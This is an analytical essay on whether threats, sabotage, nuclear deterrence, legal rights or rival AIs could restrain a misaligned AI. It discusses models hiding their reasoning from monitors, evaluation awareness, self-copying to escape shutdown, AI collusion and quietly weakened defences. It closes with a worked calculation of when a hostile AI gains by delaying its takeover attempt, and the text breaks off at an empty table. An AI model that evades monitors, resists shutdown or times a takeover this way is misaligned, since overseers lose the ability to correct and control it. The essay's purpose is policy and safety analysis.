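Monitoring is easiest while the system runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can record everything the system does and read the reasoning it writes out before acting, which is more than any spy can learn about a foreign government. But *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, cites experiments in which penalising a system's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. It compares this to restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend. The penalties were part of training, so the results do not show that the systems weighed up a threat, but they do show that a system with fewer visible signs of trouble is not necessarily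 behaving better.

Developers also train AI on the practices people use to detect malicious behaviour, as Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. Even a developer that can see everything a system does may not know what else it could do. According to MIRI, developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and further training or new tools can add abilities later.

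Communicating a threat should be the easiest condition to meet, since AI systems can read. Getting the system to believe the threat is harder. Developers test their systems in staged situations, and Lemieux and Abouzeid list evaluation awareness among the problems researchers have documented, meaning that a model changes its behaviour when it infers that it is being tested. A system that has seen many staged threats might mistake a real one for another test.

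### Stopping a system that has copied itself

A threat to shut down an AI system is credible only if people can carry it out. Shutting the system down is fairly simple when it runs in one place, and much harder if it has copied itself elsewhere.

To spread without help, a system would have to copy its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from its developer's computers, set up other computers to run on, and avoid the people looking for it. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a set of tests called RepliBench to measure such abilities. Generous and colleagues cite it as evidence that large models show the potential to replicate on their own. Showing the necessary skills in a test is weaker evidence than surviving for months in the outside world. But the tests are well over a year old, and AI systems have become much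 more capable since.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, considers what people could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer chose three extreme measures that someone could in principle take alone and at short notice:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground can damage electronics over a wide area. It would also damage the power grids and communications that people need, and the areas outside its range would be unaffected.
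- **A global internet shutdown.** This would separate the copies from one another, but each copy could keep running wherever it had power. Nobody has a single switch for the whole internet, and the copies could resume contact when people restored it.
- **Specialised AI tools.** People could release other AI programs to find and remove the copies. These programs would have to be good enough to find copies that were hiding, and people would have to trust them with access to much of the world's computing.

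Barrett and Baum's model includes something like the third measure, which they call AI enforcement. They expect more intelligent systems to be better enforcers, so a tool that is safe because it is limited might also be too weak to enforce well.

Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options" like these as though they were viable. According to the same article, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach. Stopping it might mean shutting down all or large parts of the internet.

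Sabotage that destroys only some of a rogue AI's copies might achieve little. MIRI, discussing sabotage of a rival country's AI hardware, gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Losing 11 per cent of its chips would slow a company down, but a rogue AI might be able to start again even after losing 99 per cent of its copies.

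The system would also have to believe that people were willing to act. An internet shutdown would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and a system that understood this might expect governments to hesitate. Between states, an escalation ladder can help. The defender starts with small measures and moves to larger ones, which shows resolve and gives the other side a chance to back down. The same approach could be a mistake against a system that copies itself, because starting with small measures would give it more time to spread.

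### Finding someone to blame and something to threaten

People cannot retaliate until they know who attacked them. As Generous and colleagues point out, a country that launches nuclear missiles cannot expect to remain anonymous, because satellites detect launches and scientists can analyse the debris. They worry that AI could produce sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are much harder to trace, or spread disinformation to hide who was responsible.

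In a RAND role-playing exercise described in its *Infinite Potential* report, participants acted as the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The attacker's identity turned out to be one of the main things they needed to know to shape an international response. The exercise shows what people would want to know in such a crisis, but the one-week delay was scripted and does not predict how long a real investigation would take.

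Doubt about the attacker's identity weakens the threat. If an AI expects people to trace a failed attack only one time in five, a loss of 10 becomes an expected loss of 2. In the first example, the threshold would fall from 27 to about 22 per cent. Punishing every suspect would not solve this. If people deleted all copies of a model because one had attacked, the peaceful copies would gain nothing by staying peaceful, and S would fall for each of them.

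Even if people identify the right system, they may have little to threaten it with. States can threaten one another's cities, armies and economies. An AI may have none of these, and deleting one copy may not matter to it if others can continue the work. Deleting every copy could be a large loss to it, but finding them all would be difficult. A system might also have money or computing power to lose, or projects it wants to complete.

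A threat can deter an AI system only if it targets something the system values, so people would need to know what that is before choosing one. In the RAND exercise, the agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives".

Threats are weakest when shutdown is coming anyway. If the peaceful option ends the same way as defeat, S equals −L and the threshold is zero, however unpleasant that ending is. This could be common, because companies regularly replace old models with new ones. A company could improve the peaceful option by promising to store a retired model and perhaps run it again, but that would help only if the model cared about its own future and believed the promise.

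### Whether an AI would respond to threats

Generous and colleagues conclude that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful rogue AI. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. In their view, an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect. They add that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term.

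This argument combines being unresponsive to threats with being invulnerable. The paper describes the AI as "self-preserving", and a system that wants to survive might pay close attention to a credible threat of destruction. Generous and colleagues most clearly describe a system that has made itself hard to destroy, which would ignore threats because it had good reason to think that people could not carry them out.

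The paper's recommendations are also compatible with deterrence by denial. It recommends an isolated machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, better secrecy about detection methods, and teams and resources that are ready before an emergency. All of these would lower a rogue AI's chance of success. They might also discourage it from attacking if it knew about them and could estimate its chances. The paper is therefore a stronger argument against relying on punishment than against deterrence in general.

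Lawyers who study AI crime are more optimistic about punishment. In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) discuss a trading system that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts. Nobody can legitimately be held criminally responsible, because the designer did not intend the crime and the system lacks the qualities that would make it blameworthy. Nerantzi and Sartor propose focusing on deterrence instead of blame. Economists sometimes describe an imaginary person, *homo economicus*, who obeys the law only when crime is unprofitable. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that AI is a real version of this person, a *machina economica*, which can be deterred because it treats penalties as costs.

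In the economic theory of crime, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain to deter a crime. A system that could make $1 million by manipulating a market, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, would need to expect a penalty of more than $10 million. At a 1 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. Deterrence could work for a company's trading system, whose owner has records of every trade, but it would work less well for a rogue AI that nobody could trace.

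The system must also give weight to the penalty when it chooses what to do. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes to ensure this by building a compliance mechanism, or "AI deterrence formula", into AI agents in advance. Punishment could fall on people who failed to include the mechanism or who carelessly delegated their decisions to an AI. This approach depends on developers being able to control how their systems make decisions. In a misaligned system, that control has already failed in some respect, although the compliance mechanism might still work even if other parts of the training did not.

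### Dependence on chips, power and people

An AI system cannot run without chips and electricity, and for now people make the chips, operate the power stations and repair the data centres. This dependence gives people something to threaten. It also makes victory less valuable to the system, because a system that killed or drove away those people might soon stop working. If this reduced W from 100 to 40 in the first example, the threshold would rise from 27 to 60 per cent.

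An AI system's dependence on people to maintain its hardware is a reason to doubt that it could destroy humanity without endangering itself, even if it had excellent software skills. This dependence is less reassuring about loss of control, since the system could keep people alive and persuade, pay or force them to do the maintenance. It also offers little protection against a system that did not understand its own needs or did not care whether it survived.

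Robots that could do the necessary physical work would remove most of an AI system's need for people. Meanwhile, people are becoming more dependent on AI, so carrying out a threat to switch it off would harm them more.

MIRI argues that people should act much earlier, when advanced chips are being made or gathered in data centres, because monitoring is practical at those stages. Its proposal concerns states that want to prevent dangerous AI from being built, but the same facilities also matter once such a system exists. A rogue AI that needed thousands of specialised chips would have fewer places to hide than one that could run on ordinary computers.

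### Bargaining instead of fighting

Even enemies usually have a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this idea to AI using James Fearon's bargaining model of war between states.

Suppose that people and an AI are competing for resources worth 100. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war and taking everything, and the war would cost each side 10. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 20 and people with 60, so both sides would do better under any agreement that gives the AI between 20 and 40. In the attack inequality, such an agreement raises S enough that the AI would not gain by attacking.

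Goldstein thinks people and AI might nevertheless fail to agree, for three reasons. The first is that they may disagree about who would win. If the AI put its own chance at 60 per cent, it would demand at least 50, while people who still believed the chance was 30 per cent would offer no more than 40. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the war would involve new kinds of weapons, and AIs and people may analyse the same information differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

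More intelligence would not necessarily solve this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that bargaining often fails because each side has an incentive to keep information private, not because either lacks ability. An AI that had found a flaw in a country's defences could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but people would then repair it.

The balance of power may also shift. Suppose that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 80 per cent next year. It could then demand at least 70, leaving people with no more than 30. If people fought now, they could expect 60. The AI could promise not to ask for more later, but nothing would make it keep the promise. People would therefore have a reason to attack first, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to stay peaceful. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent such shifts.

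Goldstein's final concern is that humans and an AI might be unable to limit a war between them. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities, protect prisoners or keep the fighting within certain borders, because each side has the same kinds of things to protect. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory, or a role in democratic institutions, so that the two sides have more in common. If he is right about the lack of limits, a war could become much more destructive than either side wanted.

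Goldstein restricts his theory to AI with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems pose little risk to humanity and much stronger ones have no need to bargain. He compares the stronger systems to people stepping on ant-hills. In the numerical example, an AI that was certain to win at no cost would accept nothing less than the full 100. The theory applies to the period before any system has a decisive advantage, and to systems that never gain one, so it does not contradict Bostrom's claim about a system that has one.

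### Legal rights as an incentive

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make peace more attractive. They argue that people and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below illustrate this, with the AI's first in each pair.

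| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. AIs and people could then make many small exchanges over a long period, each benefiting both sides. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection the law gives some animals, would have little effect by comparison.

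If lasting trade raised the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. But fighting back would still be better than remaining peaceful under attack, so each side would need to trust that the other was not about to attack. The uncertainty and power shifts described in Goldstein's other paper could undermine that trust. AIs would also have to believe that people would not repeal the rights when keeping them became inconvenient.

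Another possible drawback of rights is that AIs could use the property they owned to become stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein himself imagines AIs pooling their money, funding their own police forces and running corporations powerful enough to rival states. In the first example, rights that raised S from 20 to 60 would raise the threshold from 27 to 64 per cent. A system whose chance of winning stayed at 20 per cent would have no reason to attack before or after it gained these rights, but it would have one if its new wealth raised that chance to 70 per cent.

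## Whether states and rival AI systems can hold a leading system in check

Even a system that ignored threats might fail to dominate the world. Foreign governments could wreck the project before its developers finished the system, nuclear-armed states could retaliate against the country that owned it, and rival AI systems could resist it.

### Sabotage before the system is finished

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that when one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it is complete. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals have a reason to interfere whether or not the developers can control their AI, because a controlled AI may let the developers' country dominate the others, and an uncontrolled one puts every country in danger.

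MAIM deters governments, not AI systems. The AI that rival states fear does not exist yet or is still in training, so it doesn't matter whether threats would deter it. In Barrett and Baum's model, successful sabotage would prevent the takeoff, so nobody would have to deter the system later. But once a misaligned system had copied itself elsewhere, it would be too late to stop it by bombing the data centre where it began.

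Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or its power supply.
5. The rival attacks or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

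Secret sabotage is practical partly because training results are hard to predict even without interference, so developers may blame bad luck or a bug for a failure. Open attacks are hard to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues say no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

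Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, without any treaty, but that states should make it more stable. They suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. They would also put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a facility is keeping the rules. They hope the standoff will give states time to reach a more cooperative arrangement, and do not expect it to last for decades.

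### Where to draw the line, and who can see it

Governments need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as the trigger, meaning AI research that runs without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

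MIRI objects that this line comes very late. Automation of research increases smoothly, so there may be no obvious moment to respond, and the final stage might be over before a rival noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

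That example is only partly reassuring. Everyone can see a blackout that covers half a country, but a company that replaces its researchers with AI over eighteen months may look much the same from outside. Foreign governments would need spies or inspectors to notice the change. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail and might start a wider conflict.

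Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the standoff is stable only while states can easily observe and sabotage one another's projects. Both are probably easy while advanced AI needs many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change. Companies' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

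In 2025 AI companies' security was closer to poor. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) places them generally at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to defeat a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not want companies to reach level five. But weak security may also make it easier for a misaligned system to copy itself to outside computers.

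### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state told to stop its AI project or lose it has little reason to stop, because it ends up without the project either way. An AI system that faces deletion whatever it does is in a similar position.

Sabotage might not end the project. MIRI expects developers to notice when training goes wrong and return to a saved copy of the model. In two role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. MIRI reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small. To deter a determined state, rivals might therefore have to threaten punishment beyond the loss of its project. Such threats would give the state more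 reason to comply but would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. They also doubt that any government would continue regardless once it understood what was coming. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project down, but a less convincing defence of deterrence. A delay prevents a total catastrophe only if people use the extra time to make AI safe or to agree on limits.

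Critics also worry that the threat of sabotage would encourage governments to hurry. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. Because the risk of extinction is shared but only the winner benefits from winning, each country has a reason to launch an unfinished system first.

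Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this fear. They think that governments in a race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A country might also attack early. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

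MAIM's defenders argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Inspections and a clear escalation ladder would at least give governments options short of war. That may be right, but it does not make MAIM a dependable check on a leading system. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium in a world that relies on sabotage and higher in an American race to superintelligence, but they rate the risk of war as high in both.

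Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and lowering or raising all three by ten percentage points would change the result to 15 or 39 per cent. He also notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the Americans to fight back, so the last two claims are not fully independent.

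### What it would take to defeat a nuclear deterrent

If sabotage fails and a state, or the AI that has taken control of it, completes a powerful system, its rivals may still have nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, who works on AI and nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls second-strike capability the central pillar of deterrence. This is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

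A leading AI power could gain a great deal without overcoming its rivals' ability to launch a second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues call an advantage, perhaps in drones or cyberweapons, "subnuclear dominance" if it lets a state subdue its opponents while their nuclear arsenals remain intact. They call it a "strategic monopoly" if it also overcomes the arsenals. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to Bostrom's world domination on the stronger reading, because a defeated country that still has a second strike can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

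*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026; also published in AI Frontiers) explains that a country attempting a disarming strike must simultaneously destroy the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers and prevent it from launching on warning, which means firing back as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles.

One submarine can carry hundreds of warheads, according to the article, so missing even one could be disastrous. An attacker must know where every submarine is and destroy them all within minutes. If a country has ten at sea, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

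That calculation treats the chances of finding each submarine as independent. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "transparent ocean", in which some new technology reveals every submarine at once. The attacker's chance of success would then depend mostly on whether the technology worked, and ten submarines would offer little more protection than one.

**Mobile launchers.** China and Russia carry some of their missiles on vehicles, which they can disperse when they expect trouble. The United States, Britain and France have no such launchers. AI might find the launchers by combining many sources of intelligence, but the attacker would need to hit them before they moved again. A surprise attack would be easier than one during a crisis, when the launchers might already be dispersed, but signs that a rival was about to complete a superintelligence could well cause a crisis.

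**Missile defence.** The attacker could try to shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike. The United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s to intercept Soviet missiles, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it never produced a defence that could stop them all. The task is easier after a successful first strike, which leaves fewer missiles to intercept. If 50 warheads survived and the defence stopped 90 per cent, five would get through. That prospect would probably deter most governments, though it might not deter an AI that cared nothing about cities. Building and deploying a large missile defence system would also give rivals time to notice.

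**Command systems.** A state can retaliate only if someone can give the order and the order arrives. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* presents cyberattacks on command communications as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from a strike, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons probably have vulnerabilities. Even a temporary disruption might give the attacker enough time to destroy the remaining launchers and submarines.

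The attacker could never be sure that this would work, because testing it on a real nuclear network might start a war. Some states also have systems designed to launch a retaliatory strike even if normal command fails. Delaney adds that a country can physically separate its nuclear command network from other computers, which makes remote access much harder.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI may improve every part of a disarming strike but that near-total certainty will remain "brutally hard" to achieve. Delaney agrees. He considers more exotic methods, such as tiny drones that block missile launch mechanisms with small explosions, and still expects dozens of warheads to survive.

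Other analysts are more worried about AI's effect on nuclear stability. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that autonomous weapons able to attack nuclear forces may undermine stability by threatening second-strike capabilities. It also warns that AI used outside nuclear weapon systems may leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, goes further, suggesting that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. By pimpale's definition, the attacker gains a decisive advantage only if it can disable every other state's arsenal at once and avoid unacceptable damage.

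These views differ mainly in how large an AI advantage they consider. Better software for analysing satellite images would not make a disarming strike safe. A system that could do decades of military research in a few years might, but nobody knows whether it could find a way to locate submarines or how long the new equipment would take to build. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong check on a state that is slightly ahead in AI, but it may not restrain one that is far ahead. Deterrence can also fail because a government that believes its weapons are vulnerable has a reason to use them early.

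Nuclear retaliation works less well against the AI itself. Governments would first have to know what to hit. A misaligned system that needed power grids and data centres would have something to lose, and Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might set American AI development back by years. But a system could also avoid retaliation, without having to find nuclear-armed submarines, by persuading the owners of the weapons that it was on their side.

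### AI systems that police one another

In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, Steve Omohundro proposed a society of AIs and people under a shared constitution. A reader of Katja Grace's guide transcribed part of the discussion. Omohundro thought people probably couldn't monitor AIs faster and more powerful than themselves, "but AIs could monitor AIs". Under his proposal, each member would want to follow the law and have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. He said work on the idea was only beginning and would need economists, psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers.

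Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has also argued that people could have many AI systems check one another, and that designers could make collusion difficult by varying the systems and limiting their communication. Under Barrett and Baum's "AI enforcement", AI systems built for the purpose would do a similar job. All these proposals require enough AI systems that do the job honestly to outweigh any that do not.

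In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defenders could hold out even if their AI were weaker. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading American company, OpenBrain, builds a misaligned superintelligence that wins the government's trust and then kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes this ending. He thinks people could defend themselves against each of the AI's methods, which are biological weapons, hacking and persuasion.

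Buterin's main argument is that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings by then. He also imagines wearable devices that make and inject treatments for new infections, and AI that runs on a person's own computer and is loyal to that person. He prefers such protections to a powerful authority that hunts down every threat, because a hostile AI could take over that authority.

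Buterin thinks a war with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous but unlikely to kill everyone cleanly, as happens in the scenario. If he is right, some attempts at a total catastrophe would cause only a partial one. Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, but still thought humanity's position would be grim once everyone trusted a misaligned superintelligence.

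### How far behind the defenders can be

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could deploy the right countermeasures against any particular attack. But he thought that in a takeoff as fast as the one in his scenario, defenders six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack they had not considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader.

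Tom Davidson thought a six-month lead would be fine because a superintelligence would still need factories, robots and other physical infrastructure. These might take years to build, and the defenders could catch up in the meantime. He saw this as a reason not to combine all advanced AI development in one project. The two figures differ by only three months, but they lead to opposite policies, and both rest on guesses about how quickly an AI could turn new ideas into equipment.

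In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Buterin said the worst case would be a sudden jump, such as someone discovering an algorithm or a form of nanotechnology that lets them find all the other improvements before anyone else.

A small gap between the leading AI and its rivals is also not enough to keep the leader in check if every system near the front is misaligned. Kokotajlo expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months, which he thinks would leave the trustworthy systems too far behind to help. Another participant, abramdemski, added that even hundreds of companies might train their AIs with similar methods and data, and so give them similar faults. In the scenario itself, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could quietly produce poor versions of any defence that would obstruct it.

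Davidson suggested that a company could test for that kind of sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and human experts for their own list, then becoming suspicious if the AI had missed the best ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the results. The AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and some employees would become alarmed but fail to convince the rest. Lukas Finnveden thought that the test could have a real effect if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo accepted this, as he had been imagining leaders who already trusted the AI.

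Yudkowsky doubted more generally that defensive AI would naturally keep pace with harmful AI. If it did, he asked, why had nobody already built a system to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged? He also noted that after Covid-19, governments did not shut down research on making viruses more dangerous. These examples show that defence can lag when nobody makes it a priority. They are weaker evidence that it would lag if governments expected an attack and had AI that could help prevent it.

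### Collusion and dividing the spoils

Rival AI systems do not check one another if they would rather work together against people. Finnveden argued that if several superintelligences existed and all were misaligned, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". They might all do better by sharing what people now own than by fighting one another for everything.

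Another participant, GideonF, thought people might be able to break up such a coalition. Suppose three AIs each plan to take a third of the future's resources, and people offer one of them 80 per cent for helping to defeat the other two. If both plans are equally likely to succeed, the AI does better by accepting if it thinks there is at least a 42 per cent chance that people will keep their promise. The offer is more attractive in a larger coalition, because each member's share is smaller.

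Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce the bargain. The AI might help them defeat its rivals and then turn on them once it no longer needed them. People could ask it for tools to verify that it would keep its word, but it could build hidden faults into those tools. Finnveden agreed with GideonF that collusion was not certain, but thought humanity was unlikely to credibly offer such a large share.

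The AIs would also have to prove their intentions to one another and divide the gains, and each might fear betrayal. Superintelligent systems could be much better than people at solving these problems, for example by examining one another's code, but nobody has shown that they would be. Current evidence covers simpler cases. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but they all came from one company and did not have to bargain as rivals.

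Collusion between AI systems is least likely when they have different goals and few chances to communicate, and when at least one would report the others rather than join them. How much the systems differ matters more than how many companies build them. Ten systems with the same fault could be a weaker check than two trained in very different ways.

### One system or several

If several systems can take over together, total catastrophe does not require a *single* system that no one can deter. People might be able to stop any member of a coalition acting alone, but the coalition could still be too strong for everyone else. The arguments about invulnerability would then apply to the group. A single system is still a simpler route to total catastrophe, because a coalition is probably more fragile: its members can come into conflict or accept a better offer.

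AI systems could also displace people without planning to, as in the gradual takeover Sotala describes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the erosion of control and attribute it to competition. Companies that let AI make decisions outpace those that do not, so their competitors follow. Armies face the same pressure because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

Rivalry between AI systems therefore does not restrain this process and may speed it up. In the plan that includes MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI in their economies and armed forces to stay competitive. They also want people to keep meaningful control, but that may become harder as the competition intensifies.

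Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise list gradual takeover and a slow build-up of disruptions as dangers separate from a takeover by misaligned AI. They argue that a very fast intelligence explosion would make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own systems, and so less likely to dominate anyone. This weakens the case for racing but does not protect humanity.

### Which counterweights need a close race

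Rival AI systems' ability to check a leading system depends most on how closely they trail it. Kokotajlo estimates that a competitor within three months of the leader might be able to help, but one six months behind would probably be too late. The leading American companies are close enough to each other to qualify, if they stay that close during a takeoff. Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, which is too far behind to qualify, though they would be closer to useful on Davidson's view. In both cases, the second-place system must also be trustworthy.

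Sabotage can work across a much wider gap in AI capability, because a country with poor AI can still cut cables or fire missiles at a data centre. Secret cyberattacks are harder for a country that is far behind, so it might have to choose between open attack and doing nothing. It must also act before the leader builds better defences. Sabotage may not be necessary if the race stays close. Delaney points out that China would have less reason to attack American projects if it expected to catch up quickly by copying them or stealing their models.

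A country that trails in AI can threaten nuclear retaliation even if its own AI is poor. The threat should still deter a leader who is a few months ahead, since the leader would still have to build and deploy the means to destroy or block nearly every weapon. A much larger lead could make the threat ineffective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability. A one-level lead might achieve little, but a system at level 30 could dominate rivals still at level 15.

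## When a hostile AI system would act, and what the incidents of 2026 show

A misaligned AI system that wants power has to choose when to try for it. If it waits until it is nearly certain to win, people will see no failed attempt beforehand, and the first disaster it causes will be total. If it acts while it is still weak, it will probably lose, but it may cause a partial catastrophe first.

A hostile AI system can benefit from waiting because AI systems are becoming more capable and people are giving them more control. But in the meantime, the developer may replace it with a newer model, discover its plans or change its goals by retraining it. Another AI with different goals may also take over first.

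### When waiting is worth the risk

Let *p* be the system's chance of success if it attacks now, and *p′* its chance if it attacks one period later, perhaps in a few months. Let *h* be the risk that someone replaces or overtakes it before then. The system can attack later only if it is still there to do so, so waiting gives it an overall chance of (1 − h) · p′. It should wait when

(1 − h) · p′ > p.

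Suppose h is 30 per cent and the system would have a 10 per cent chance of success today. If its chance will be 20 per cent next period, waiting gives it 0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent, so it should wait. If its chance will be only 12 per cent, waiting gives it 8.4 per cent, and it does better by attacking now. At this level of risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of success grows by at least about 43 per cent each period.

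A system that looked only one period ahead could still attack too early. Suppose its chance of success was 10 per cent now, 12 per cent in the next period and 40 per cent in the one after, and that it had a 70 per cent chance of remaining able to attack after each period. Waiting one period would give it only a 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 per cent chance, so it would attack at once. Waiting two periods would give it 0.7 × 0.7 × 40 = 19.6 per cent, almost twice its chance if it attacked now.

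A hostile AI system eventually gains nothing by waiting, because its chance of success cannot exceed 100 per cent. If it faces a 30 per cent risk of replacement, waiting no longer helps once its chance of success reaches 70 per cent. If the risk is only 1 per cent, it can benefit from waiting until its chance of success reaches 99 per cent.

The table compares four systems that differ only in their risk of replacement. Each system's chance of success rises over seven periods, from 10 per cent to 20, 40, 70, 90, 97 and 99 per cent. Each system attacks in the period that gives it the best overall chance of success.

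| Risk of replacement per period | Period in which it attacks | Replaced before attacking | Attacks and fails | Attacks and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
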